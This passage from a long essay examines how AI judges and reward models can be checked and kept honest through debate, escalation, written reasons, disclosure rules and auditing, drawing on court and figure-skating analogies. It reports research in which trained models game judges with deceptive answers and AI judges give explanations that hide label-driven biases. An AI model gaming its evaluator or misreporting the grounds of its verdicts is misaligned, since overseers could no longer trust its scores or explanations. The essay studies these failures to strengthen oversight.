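Comparing two answers also doesn't expose faults they share. If two programs have the same security hole, one still wins, and the loser can't cite the hole on appeal. In reinforcement learning, the competing answers usually come from a single model, so no developer loses when the judge picks the wrong one.

### Creating an opponent

When a submission has no rival, the operator can have another model argue against it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a scheme of this kind, AI safety via debate, in 2018. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes it as two AI agents arguing for opposing answers and a human judge deciding which case is more compelling.

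According to a theoretical result in the proposal, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides argue optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Chess helps explain the result. To prove that White wins from a given position, someone may have to examine a vast number of possible games. But if two perfect players play on from that position, a spectator only has to see who wins. Similarly, each side in a debate picks out the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge does not have to search for it.

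Real debaters may miss the weakest point, and even if they find it, the judge may not understand it. *The Oversight Game* cites 2024 research in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the difference in ability was too large.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controls for what each judge believed before the debate, because a judge that already knew the answer from its training could make debate look more useful than it is. People corrected their judgments, and those who had been less confident benefited more. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, removing more than a third of the errors. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The two models were about equally accurate before the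 debate, so a judge's accuracy without debate is a poor guide to how well it will judge an argument.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate as a source of training rewards. The disagreement matters because training rewards both debaters for whatever persuades the judge, so a debater can learn tricks of its own as well as expose its opponent's.

In the example with 1,000 submissions, the judge accepted 450 good ones and 100 weak ones. An opposing model that attacks all 550 reduces the total number of errors only if its success rate against the weak submissions is more than 4.5 times its success rate against the good ones. If it succeeds against 60% of the weak submissions and 10% of the good ones, it removes 60 errors and creates 45. A developer who rewards the opponent for every reversal will train it to attack good work too. Rewarding it only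 for valid objections requires ground truth for at least some cases.

The opponent should also be independent of the evaluated system. A model from the same family might overlook the same faults, and a company that supplied both would benefit from a weak opponent.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) proposes a fuller division of labour for judging code. It argues that a single judge has to collect the facts, consider them both favourably and critically, and decide, and that in practice the favourable view tends to win. Instead, an examiner first lists the facts, such as how the program handles errors and what its tests cover, without commenting on quality. An advocate then argues for the highest score those facts support, and a challenger argues against it. Finally, an adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the examiner's list and gives reasons before assigning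 scores.

Some findings have fixed consequences. If the adjudicator confirms a critical resource leak, where a program fails to release something it has finished using, the score for robustness cannot exceed 2 out of 5. The advocate can dispute whether the leak exists, but not the cap on the score. This limits how much leniency or persuasion can affect the result.

The design is still untested, and the paper warns that in other work debate has increased confidence without improving accuracy. The design also relies heavily on the examiner. If a submission misleads the examiner into leaving out a fault, the adjudicator must check the challenger's claim against an incomplete record.

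### Escalation when the judge is unsure

A case can also reach a second judge without any complaint. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start with a cheap judge and pass a case to a stronger one whenever the first is not confident enough. If the last judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. Their method guarantees that

P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

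where λ is the confidence threshold and α is the rate of disagreement that the user will tolerate. To find λ, the method uses a set of cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold, lowers it step by step and stops before the disagreement rate, with an allowance for luck, exceeds α. The guarantee itself can fail if the sample is unrepresentative by chance, but the user sets a limit on how often this happens.

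Language models tend to overstate their confidence. Jung and colleagues therefore have the judge imitate five human annotators, using examples of each annotator's choices, and measure confidence by how much the five imitations agree. On one set of questions, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095.

They tested the system on summaries, aiming for 90% agreement and accepting a 10% risk of missing that target. They used 500 cases to set the thresholds. The system gave a verdict on 55.7% of the cases, and more than half of those verdicts came from the two cheaper judges. It met its target in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions. Trusting GPT-4 Turbo whenever it reported at least 90% confidence produced verdicts on 89.6% of cases, but met the target in 42% of repetitions.

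The guarantee covers agreement with people, who can be wrong, and it leaves the other 44.3% of the summaries without a verdict. It also assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption by changing the evaluated system's answers.

A threshold can become much less reliable during training. In Wang's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter judge, at most 58% of the answers the judge accepted before training could have been correct (33 of every 57), compared with at most 27% after training (25 of every 91). The score was in effect the judge's confidence that an answer was correct. Training favours tricks that make the judge confident over tricks that leave it in doubt, so the most successful manipulation is the least likely to trigger an escalation.

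Confident errors also occur when nobody is manipulating the judge. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges factual claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicted. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a panel of three judges read a general refutation and an exception for some people with lung disease. The panel declared the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96. Across 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the panel gave one-sided verdicts on 18.7%, and four individual judges gave them on 21.3% to 48.0%.

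An operator can instead escalate verdicts according to what is at stake. The automatic rescoring in Texas depends on how close a pupil is to the next level, not on how confident the marker was. But it covers only pupils just below the boundary, who would benefit from a correction, and not those who may have crossed it by mistake. A benchmark's operator could do the reverse and send every verdict that ranks a product first or approves it for release to a second judge, however confident the first judge was.

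### What makes the second judge better?

A reversal shows that two judges disagreed but doesn't prove that the second was right. Scott Brister, the chief justice of a Texas court, made this point in 2025 when he ruled against school districts that had sued over computer scoring. Of the scores raised after a challenge in 2026, 42% had come from human markers, who mark only about a quarter of the essays. Human markers therefore often overrule each other too, though this doesn't show that they mark worse than the computer, since the state may give them harder essays and the districts choose which scores to challenge.

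Appealing to a more capable judge helps correct ordinary mistakes. In Jung and colleagues' tests on summaries, Mistral-7B agreed with the human majority 69.6% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 78.8%. A more capable judge helps less when it shares the weaker one's flaws. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers trained to score well with a small judge also misled two much larger ones. Appealing to a judge from a different developer doesn't guarantee a correction either. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so no appeal from one to another could have corrected those errors.

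More time helps if the judge uses it to answer a different question. Xu asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence in each case was materially two-sided. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier given a one-sided verdict, but reported one in fewer than 12% of the cases where a one-sided verdict had been correct. The same model can therefore be a useful second judge for some errors, if the operator knows which question to ask.

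New evidence can matter more than a better judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports 13 times that automatic checks rejected or reversed a change to an agent's instructions. In six of these cases, the AI grader had approved the change, and the problem emerged only when the system reran its tests. One approved change had cut the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%. The second review here was a measurement, which persuasive writing could not influence. Human appeal courts usually work from the original trial record, but an operator who can rerun the program has little reason to accept that limit.

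For work that no test can measure, the final appeal has to go to people. Their time is expensive, and Texas officials estimate that marking every essay by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In Shavell's 2006 model, a top court influences even the cases that never reach it, because each lower judge avoids decisions that the next court would reverse. AI judges with fixed parameters don't adjust this way, so the operator has to use the human rulings to retrain them or reset their confidence thresholds. If people review only appeals and uncertain cases, the AI judges will never learn from their most confident mistakes, so people must also review some confident acceptances that nobody has challenged.

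## Do written reasons keep a judge honest?

An appeal is easier to decide when the first judge has explained the verdict, because the second judge can check the explanation instead of starting again. AI judges can write explanations at almost no cost. How well these explanations protect against corruption depends partly on whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the judge actually reached the verdict.

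### What reasons do in court

Having to give reasons limits the verdicts a judge can reach. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) describes what lawyers call the "it won't write" phenomenon, in which a judge starts drafting an opinion, finds that the argument doesn't hold together, and changes the decision.

Reasons also show the losing side what to dispute. If an insurer's lawyers win because the policy had lapsed, the customer can appeal with a receipt for the last payment. But a true reason may be of little use if it is incomplete. *Regulation B*, an American lending rule, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an applicant may fix the fault the lender named and still be refused for another fault that was enough by itself.

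In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that reasons also commit a judge in later cases, because a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. A judge who excuses a late filing because the lawyer was in hospital has implied that other lawyers in hospital deserve the same treatment. To favour only one party, the judge would have to find a distinction that other lawyers will accept.

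There is some evidence that writing reasons keeps judges closer to the rules. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, which included cases where the legal rule conflicts with what seems fair to the parties. Katz's summary in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* is that judges who write reasons tend to follow formal rules more and their own sense of fairness less.

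### Can a skilled judge justify anything?

The main objection is that judges decide first and look for reasons afterwards. *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer's book on legal reasoning, traces this view to the Texas judge Joseph Hutcheson, who wrote in 1929 that judges begin with a hunch. Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal judge, added that the hunch often depends on things the law does not recognise, such as the judge's politics or opinion of the litigants. A hunch may still be sound, as when baseball umpires who have absorbed the rules call a pitch almost without thinking.

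In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the ruling under appeal differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

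Legal training alone doesn't explain this. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools, using the same experimental design. The students' decisions followed the law, while the judges' followed sympathy. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) examined how Chinese judges justified decisions influenced by irrelevant facts. Their techniques included reinterpreting legal standards and denying that one event had caused another.

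A judge may also omit a reason because the rules do not allow it. In China, judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), Chinese judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, and the cases influenced their decisions, but the judges rarely mentioned them. Similarly, an AI judge whose rubric lists only accuracy and clarity may attribute every preference to one of the two.

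### Labels that change the verdict but not the explanation

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, explained their verdicts faithfully. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text had an invented label giving its source (human, expert, language model or unknown) or its date (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

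The verdict shift rate is the difference between how often the judge chose the first text under the two arrangements. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, and 42% of the time after the swap:

verdict shift = 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30.

The paper describes this as the proportion of verdicts that flipped, but it is a net figure. If some verdicts moved towards the older text, more than 30% must have flipped.

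The cue acknowledgement rate, the share of explanations that mention the label, was zero for both judges in every test. The judges instead attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity and completeness. Since the dates decided at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 factual comparisons, a candid judge would have mentioned them in roughly 30% or more of its explanations. It may be sensible to consider a date when the question is about science, but that would be a reason to mention it in the explanation.

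Other shifts were smaller. Swapping the dates shifted Gemini's verdicts by 16 points on the factual answers and by 4 on the stories. A change of four verdicts in 100 could be luck, because even if only four verdicts flipped, they would all flip in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Labelling one story as human and the other as a language model's caused Gemini's largest shift, 22 points.

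*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows results for two kinds of label on the short stories. Every shift favoured the newer text or the educated author.

| Judge | Shift from date label | Explanations mentioning date | Shift from education label | Explanations mentioning education |
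|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

On factual questions, the date appeared more often in two judges' explanations (57% of Qwen's and 46% of Gemma's), but their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen's explanations on these questions, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. A reader relying on the explanations would have suspected Qwen of a racial bias that hardly showed in its verdicts, and missed Claude 3 Haiku's strong preference for recent stories.

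All these judges are now old, and newer ones may react less to labels. Authors' names had little effect on the 2026 models in Ansari and colleagues' medical study, but the study did not test whether the models' explanations were faithful.

### Does it help to write the reasons first?

In the label experiments, the models had to give a verdict first and then a brief reason. A language model writes one token after another, so the reason came too late to affect the verdict. Spamann and Klöhn's judges also wrote their reasons after deciding.

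Liu asked 145 Chinese judges to decide whether a woman had acted in self-defence. After three men robbed her, she chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, fatally injuring one of them. Half the judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken as a government official, a fact that had no bearing on the charge.

| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe |
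|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years |
| Write reasons, then decide | 0.62 years | 0.96 years |
| Wait one minute, then decide | 0.65 years | 0.98 years |

Writing reasons first reduced the gap from 1.30 years to 0.34, but each group had so few judges that the reduction was only marginally significant. A compulsory one-minute wait reduced the gap about as much, so the benefit may have come from thinking for longer. In a second case, judges learned that a thief had a previous conviction, which the law treats as relevant. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not they wrote reasons first, so writing didn't make them ignore relevant facts.

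Some judges leave their opinions to clerks, so Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the effect of having someone else write the reasons and found that it made the bias worse. An operator should therefore be wary of a system in which one model gives the verdict and another explains it.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek-R1 judge wrote a reasoning trace before each verdict, but this did not prevent leniency. A keyword search of 4,560 traces found no mention of the consequences described in the prompt. Zero is only a lower bound, because a judge can refer to the consequences in other words or respond to them without writing about them. The search also may not have worked as intended, since the keywords included "production" and "consequence", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

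Questioning a judge afterwards may not reveal its real grounds either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a reason for leaving out a certain item into a model's reasoning trace, then asked the model why the item was missing and classified each reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. The study tested general models, not judges, but the conclusion in its title applies to any plan to question a judge about its verdict.

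### Quotations compared with opinions

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned the idea behind these tests into a formal condition. Let X be the texts, C an irrelevant cue such as a label, r the verdict and e the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation. In words, changing the label should change neither how likely each verdict is nor, on average, what the judge writes about it. A judge can fail the second part while passing the first. For example, it may prefer the same summary under either label, but call it "fluent" when the label names a language model and "faithful to the source" when it names an older program.

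The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on pairs of summaries with the same meaning but different wording. They compared judgments made with no labels, true labels, false labels and meaningless badges. In another test, the judge gave a verdict after seeing false labels, then learned the true labels and could revise its verdict.

When false labels did not change the verdict, about 43% of one model's explanations used language that fitted the label, compared with at most 10% for three of the other models. The paper also reports that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. These figures are doubtful because two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts are unlikely to be nearly opposite.

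The most useful part of the study compares three ways of giving reasons. Judges either gave a verdict with a brief explanation, assessed the summaries against four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency), or collected evidence first. In the last method, which the researchers call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on each criterion and supports each note with a passage from the texts. It can't change the notes afterwards and must base its scores and verdict on them. The table gives the range across the five models and includes a test in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

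| How the judge gives reasons | Verdicts changed after learning the true labels | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief explanation | 76–85% | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Assessment against criteria | 76–82% | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Quoted evidence first | 5–22% | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Criteria alone made the judges more vulnerable to padding, perhaps because a long summary is easy to praise as complete. A confident tone had a similar effect. Judges who had to quote evidence first were much harder to influence.

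Some of this resistance comes from declaring ties. Without labels, the evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, while judges giving a brief explanation almost never did. But judges using criteria also called 71% to 84% of pairs a tie, and they still changed most of their verdicts when they learned the true labels. The study covers only summaries and small models, gives no confidence intervals, and does not separate the effects of quoting and of locking the notes before scoring.

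### What unfaithful reasons are still good for

A judge's written reasons can be useful even if they had nothing to do with how the judge reached the verdict. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* cites the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, who distinguished how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. Other people can test the justification as an argument without knowing what the judge was thinking.

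Written reasons work best as a check on a judge when they contain specific factual claims. Wang's judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Calling the solution "clear and well organised" would have told a reviewer nothing about the mistake, but if the judge had written that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, the reviewer could have checked the sum and overturned the verdict. Quotations can also be checked easily, because an ordinary program can search the original text for the quoted words.

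Genuine quotations can still mislead. A judge may quote three sentences that support its verdict and leave out one that doesn't. If a quotation comes from the submission, it proves only that the submission contains those words. For example, a statement in a program's documentation that the program passes every test is much weaker evidence than a record of the tests from the operator's own computer. A model could also learn during training to write sentences that a judge is likely to quote.

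Written reasons also let an auditor check whether a judge treats like cases alike. Suppose a judge rejects a summary because it leaves out the date of an event. The auditor can remove the date from 200 summaries that the judge accepted and resubmit them. If the judge now rejects 80% of those from one developer and 20% of those from another, it isn't applying its stated rule equally. The auditor still has to find out why, since a missing date may matter more in some summaries. Few human judges could rehear 200 cases for this test.

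Finally, written reasons give an opponent claims to challenge. This is most valuable for wrong acceptances, which developers have no incentive to appeal. A second model or a person can look for false factual claims in the reasons for the acceptance. A reward model that outputs only a number provides no such claims, so a developer who wants this protection during training has to get written reasons for at least a sample of the verdicts and have them checked.

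## Which parts of judging should be public and which secret?

A judge's reasons can expose corruption only if someone outside the court can read them. Published votes also help outsiders detect corruption, but they let a briber confirm that the judge voted as agreed. Figure skating has tried both named and anonymous votes.

### Anonymous marks in figure skating

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges placed a Russian pair first, allegedly by prior agreement, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her national federation had pressed her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later took this back.

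From the next season, the International Skating Union (ISU), which runs the sport, stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It also discarded some marks at random before calculating the result. The ISU argued that anonymity would let judges secretly break a corrupt agreement, and that random discarding would force conspirators to recruit more judges to be sure of winning. When 3 of 12 judges' marks are discarded, a corrupt judge's mark has a one-in-four chance of not counting.

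Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, measured bias without the names by comparing the same skaters' scores with and without a judge from their own country on the panel:

score = b × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + skater's usual level + leniency of the round + chance.

Let b be the rise in a skater's average mark from having a compatriot on the panel. Suppose that the compatriot adds 0.3 points to the skater's mark and that seven other judges, because of traded votes, add 0.1 each. Then b is (0.3 + 7 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.125. Comparing the compatriot's mark with the other judges' marks would miss the traded votes and show a gap of only 0.2, which is worth 0.025 on the average. The preset points for difficulty and the deductions for falls showed no sign that skaters perform better when a compatriot is judging, which could also have raised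 b.

The advantage was about 20% larger in the two seasons after the reform than in the two before it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted one compatriot's influence. So there is little sign that the reform reduced favouritism, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it did harm.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of hiding the names. Anonymity, random discarding and larger panels all began in the same season, just after a scandal that may have changed judges' behaviour on its own. One change may have helped while another did harm. Anonymity may also have reduced vote trading while freeing judges to favour their own country, though some trading seems to have continued. Under a scoring system introduced later, skaters gained 0.390 points from having a compatriot on their own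 panel and 0.094 points from having one on the panel of a different event.

The ISU restored judges' names in 2016. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* then compared each judge's marks with the rest of the panel's across more than 1,600 performances. Judges gave their compatriots 3.4 extra points on average, and 27 of more than 200 judges favored compatriots so consistently that chance was not a plausible explanation. The ISU suspended two Chinese judges over their marks at the 2018 Olympics, according to Dumoulin and Mercier's *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*.

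Publicity does not guarantee a remedy, however. At the 2026 Olympics, a French judge scored a French ice-dancing couple nearly eight points higher than their American rivals. The Americans would have won without her marks (Newsday, 2026), but the International Skating Union stood by the result.

### Who needs to know what, and when?

The kinds of information involved in judging differ, so they should not all be public or all be secret. The table lists suggestions for when an operator of AI judges could release each kind.

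| Information | Who can use it well | Who can misuse it | When to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's identity | Outsiders checking for conflicts or rerunning the case | A developer tailoring work to the judge | After the verdict |
| Criteria | Honest developers | Developers who neglect whatever earns no marks | Before the work, but without the test questions |
| Individual votes | Outsiders measuring bias | A briber checking that a vote was delivered | To an auditor at once, to the public once the test is retired |
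| Reasons | The losing side, or anyone challenging an acceptance | A developer who will face the same judge again | To the parties and an auditor after the verdict, to the public once the test is retired |
| Past record | Whoever appoints the judge | A party that can choose a lenient judge | To a neutral appointing body before the work, to the public afterwards |

A leak at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, illustrates what can happen when judges' names come out too early. In November 2025, someone exploited a software fault to collect the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the total, while discussion was still under way. According to ICLR (2025), outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored all scores to their pre-discussion values and gave each paper to a new area chair, the person who recommends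 whether to accept it. ICLR later found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

Nobody can intimidate an AI judge in this way, but a developer who knows which model will judge can test their work on a copy of it. After the verdict, outsiders need more than the model's name to rerun the case. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) showed judges the opinions that other participants had given before an AI agent wrote its answer. This raised some judges' ratings of identical answers and lowered others'. The operator should therefore disclose everything the judge saw.

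A judge's past record is also more informative than its name. In the same study, judges gave only 73.3% of known correct answers a 4 or 5 out of 5, but 97.5% when they could see the benchmark's correct answer. A neutral body could use such figures to choose an accurate judge, but in skating, where national federations chose the judges, a federation could use past marks to find the most loyal one.

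The argument for hiding individual votes is weaker for AI judges than for people, because only the companies that supply the judges could profit from selling a vote. Delaying publication provides limited protection against such sales, since a buyer can promise to pay once the votes are published.

### When does it help to keep the criteria vague?

Honest developers can use a published rubric to learn what users need, but others can use it to find out what they can safely neglect. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, contrast this with the published formula that U.S. News used to rank American law schools. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test scores, or created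 jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer announces two possible pay formulas and chooses between them at random, without telling the worker the result until the work is done:

pay = α + β(x₁ + kx₂) or pay = α + β(x₂ + kx₁).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured results on the two tasks, α is fixed pay, β sets the strength of the incentive, and k is below 1, so one task counts more than the other.

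Suppose a developer has ten days to improve a product, and each day adds either 1.2 points for clarity or 1 point for accuracy. If the published score is the average of the two, spending all ten days on clarity adds (12 + 0) / 2 = 6 points, while improving both equally adds about 5.5, so the developer neglects accuracy. If the evaluator instead secretly picks one criterion at random and counts only that, working only on clarity adds either 12 points or nothing. That is still 6 on average, but improving both equally adds about 5.5 for certain, so a cautious developer will prefer it.

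A developer that cares only about the average will still gamble on clarity. Secrecy is also a poor choice if the evaluator already knows which task the developer finds easier and can adjust the published weights accordingly, or if an unbalanced product does little harm. Even when secrecy works, it exposes honest workers to risk, and the employer in the model has to pay them more to accept that risk.

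When the criteria are secret, a laboratory preparing to launch its main product may well be cautious, because one bad public score could drive away customers. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so uncertainty about the criteria doesn't push a model toward similar caution. Secret criteria should therefore influence what a laboratory decides to build more than what a model learns from each score.

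Developers should know what the task is even when the test questions are secret. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a program that must read two file formats. A hidden test can use a file that the developer has never seen, but it should not require a third format that the instructions never mentioned. Similarly, a rubric can require medical answers to mention serious side effects without revealing which drugs the test covers.

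### Changing criteria and held-out judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to secret criteria in training. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a judge not used in training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to separate test questions.

For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the training judge's score on the medical test rose to 72%. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then fell to around 28%. If the held-out judge were only stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have fallen while the training judge's rose. The held-out judge may also make mistakes, so the opposite trends are more informative than the size of the gap.

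The researchers then randomly left out some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Dropping about half of them raised the largest model's average held-out score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The decline continued, but more slowly. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than using all of them.

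The gain probably comes from noise, since the training procedure does not itself penalize risk. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first lead is always 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. The training signal is therefore less reliable for tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and they ran each setting only once.

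A developer could use the held-out judge's scores to stop training near their peak, but a different judge should then give the final grade, because the chosen version may have scored well with the first by luck. Even the new judge may share the training judge's weaknesses. In Wang's experiments, some of the deception also worked on a judge from another model family. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, two held-out judges missed the nonsense refusals, and they warn against relying on any single judge or benchmark.

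### How long can a test stay private?

Private questions protect against developers training on the test, deliberately or by accident. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a 2024 study that tested models on new arithmetic problems written to match a popular public set. Accuracy fell by up to 13% for some model families. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, checks for this kind of gap. It has a public set of questions, a similar private set, and 672 more questions in reserve in case the private set leaks. If a new model does far better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

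Even a private test gradually loses its secrecy as it is used. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) points out that every score returned to a developer reveals something about the hidden material, so the operator has to limit the number of attempts. The questions can also leak during the test, because an evaluator who uses the developer's online service sends them to the developer's computers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the test inside protected hardware, where the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot read the questions.

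Keeping a bad test secret does not make it useful. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks. Keeping the benchmarks private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most of them but further away on a few, depending on which abilities each benchmark's hidden weights rewarded. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real companies.

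### Delayed disclosure and the captured judge

A test can be kept secret until it has been run, then published so that outsiders can check it. Cruz and Aji propose an event with public rules and problems that stay sealed until developers have submitted a fixed version of their model. Before the evaluation, the organisers encrypt the problems and publish a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Afterwards they release the problems, the scoring program and the results, so outsiders can confirm that the organisers did not change the problems to favour a particular entrant.

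The hash cannot show whether a competitor saw the problems early or whether the organisers chose problems that suited one model. Cruz and Aji therefore suggest barring problem writers from entering models in the same round. The organisers also need new problems each time, because published ones can't be used in another secret test. For an AI judge, the sealed file could include the judge's version, its prompt and the rule for combining votes. Developers would still know the general criteria in advance.

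Some material, such as patient records or private screenshots, can never become public. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, publishes only total scores for its private set, but ties each evaluation to fixed versions of the data, prompt and judge. An auditor with access to those versions could repeat the test without publishing the material.

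The main objection to relying on auditors is that secrecy also protects a captured judge or auditor. When the ISU hid judges' names, it promised to monitor bias itself. BuzzFeed News later reconstructed the ISU's method from public documents and found that it would flag barely 1% of technical marks. The method examined one performance at a time, so it would miss a judge who added a few points for compatriots at every event. The ISU also kept minor sanctions secret. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) reports that the ISU also removed identifying details from the score sheets of earlier competitions.

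An outside auditor may do better, but a single auditor with exclusive access could still protect the operator. Zitzewitz (2012) argues for letting many outsiders examine the evidence, since rival analysts have a reason to expose one another's mistakes. He also suggests publishing marks as a ready-made dataset. A convenient format helps analysts, who need thousands of votes to search for bias, much more than it helps a briber, who needs to look up only one. An operator of AI judges could follow this advice by setting a release date before the evaluation begins and publishing every judge's verdicts on the retired questions, including those it would rather keep private.

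## Who checks the judges?

Publishing verdicts lets rival outsiders look for bias, but when the material has to stay private, a single auditor may do the checking. An interested party can bribe or capture that auditor, as well as anyone appointed to check the auditor. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards.

### Chains and circles of guards

In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that the regress of guards needing guards can end. Some rules need no guard, such as a one-way rule at a car park exit enforced by spikes that slash tyres. Some officials, whom he called "intervenors", refuse bribes on principle and have the power to discipline others. Voters can also act as the highest guardians by removing corrupt supervisors from office.

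However, self-interest may be enough to make guards expose corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and gave their supervisors a percentage, some of which the supervisors passed further up. Senior judicial officials, the last guards in this chain, then exposed the bribery through a sting operation, which helped their careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle invites collusion, because each guard has indirect control over the guard who watches them.

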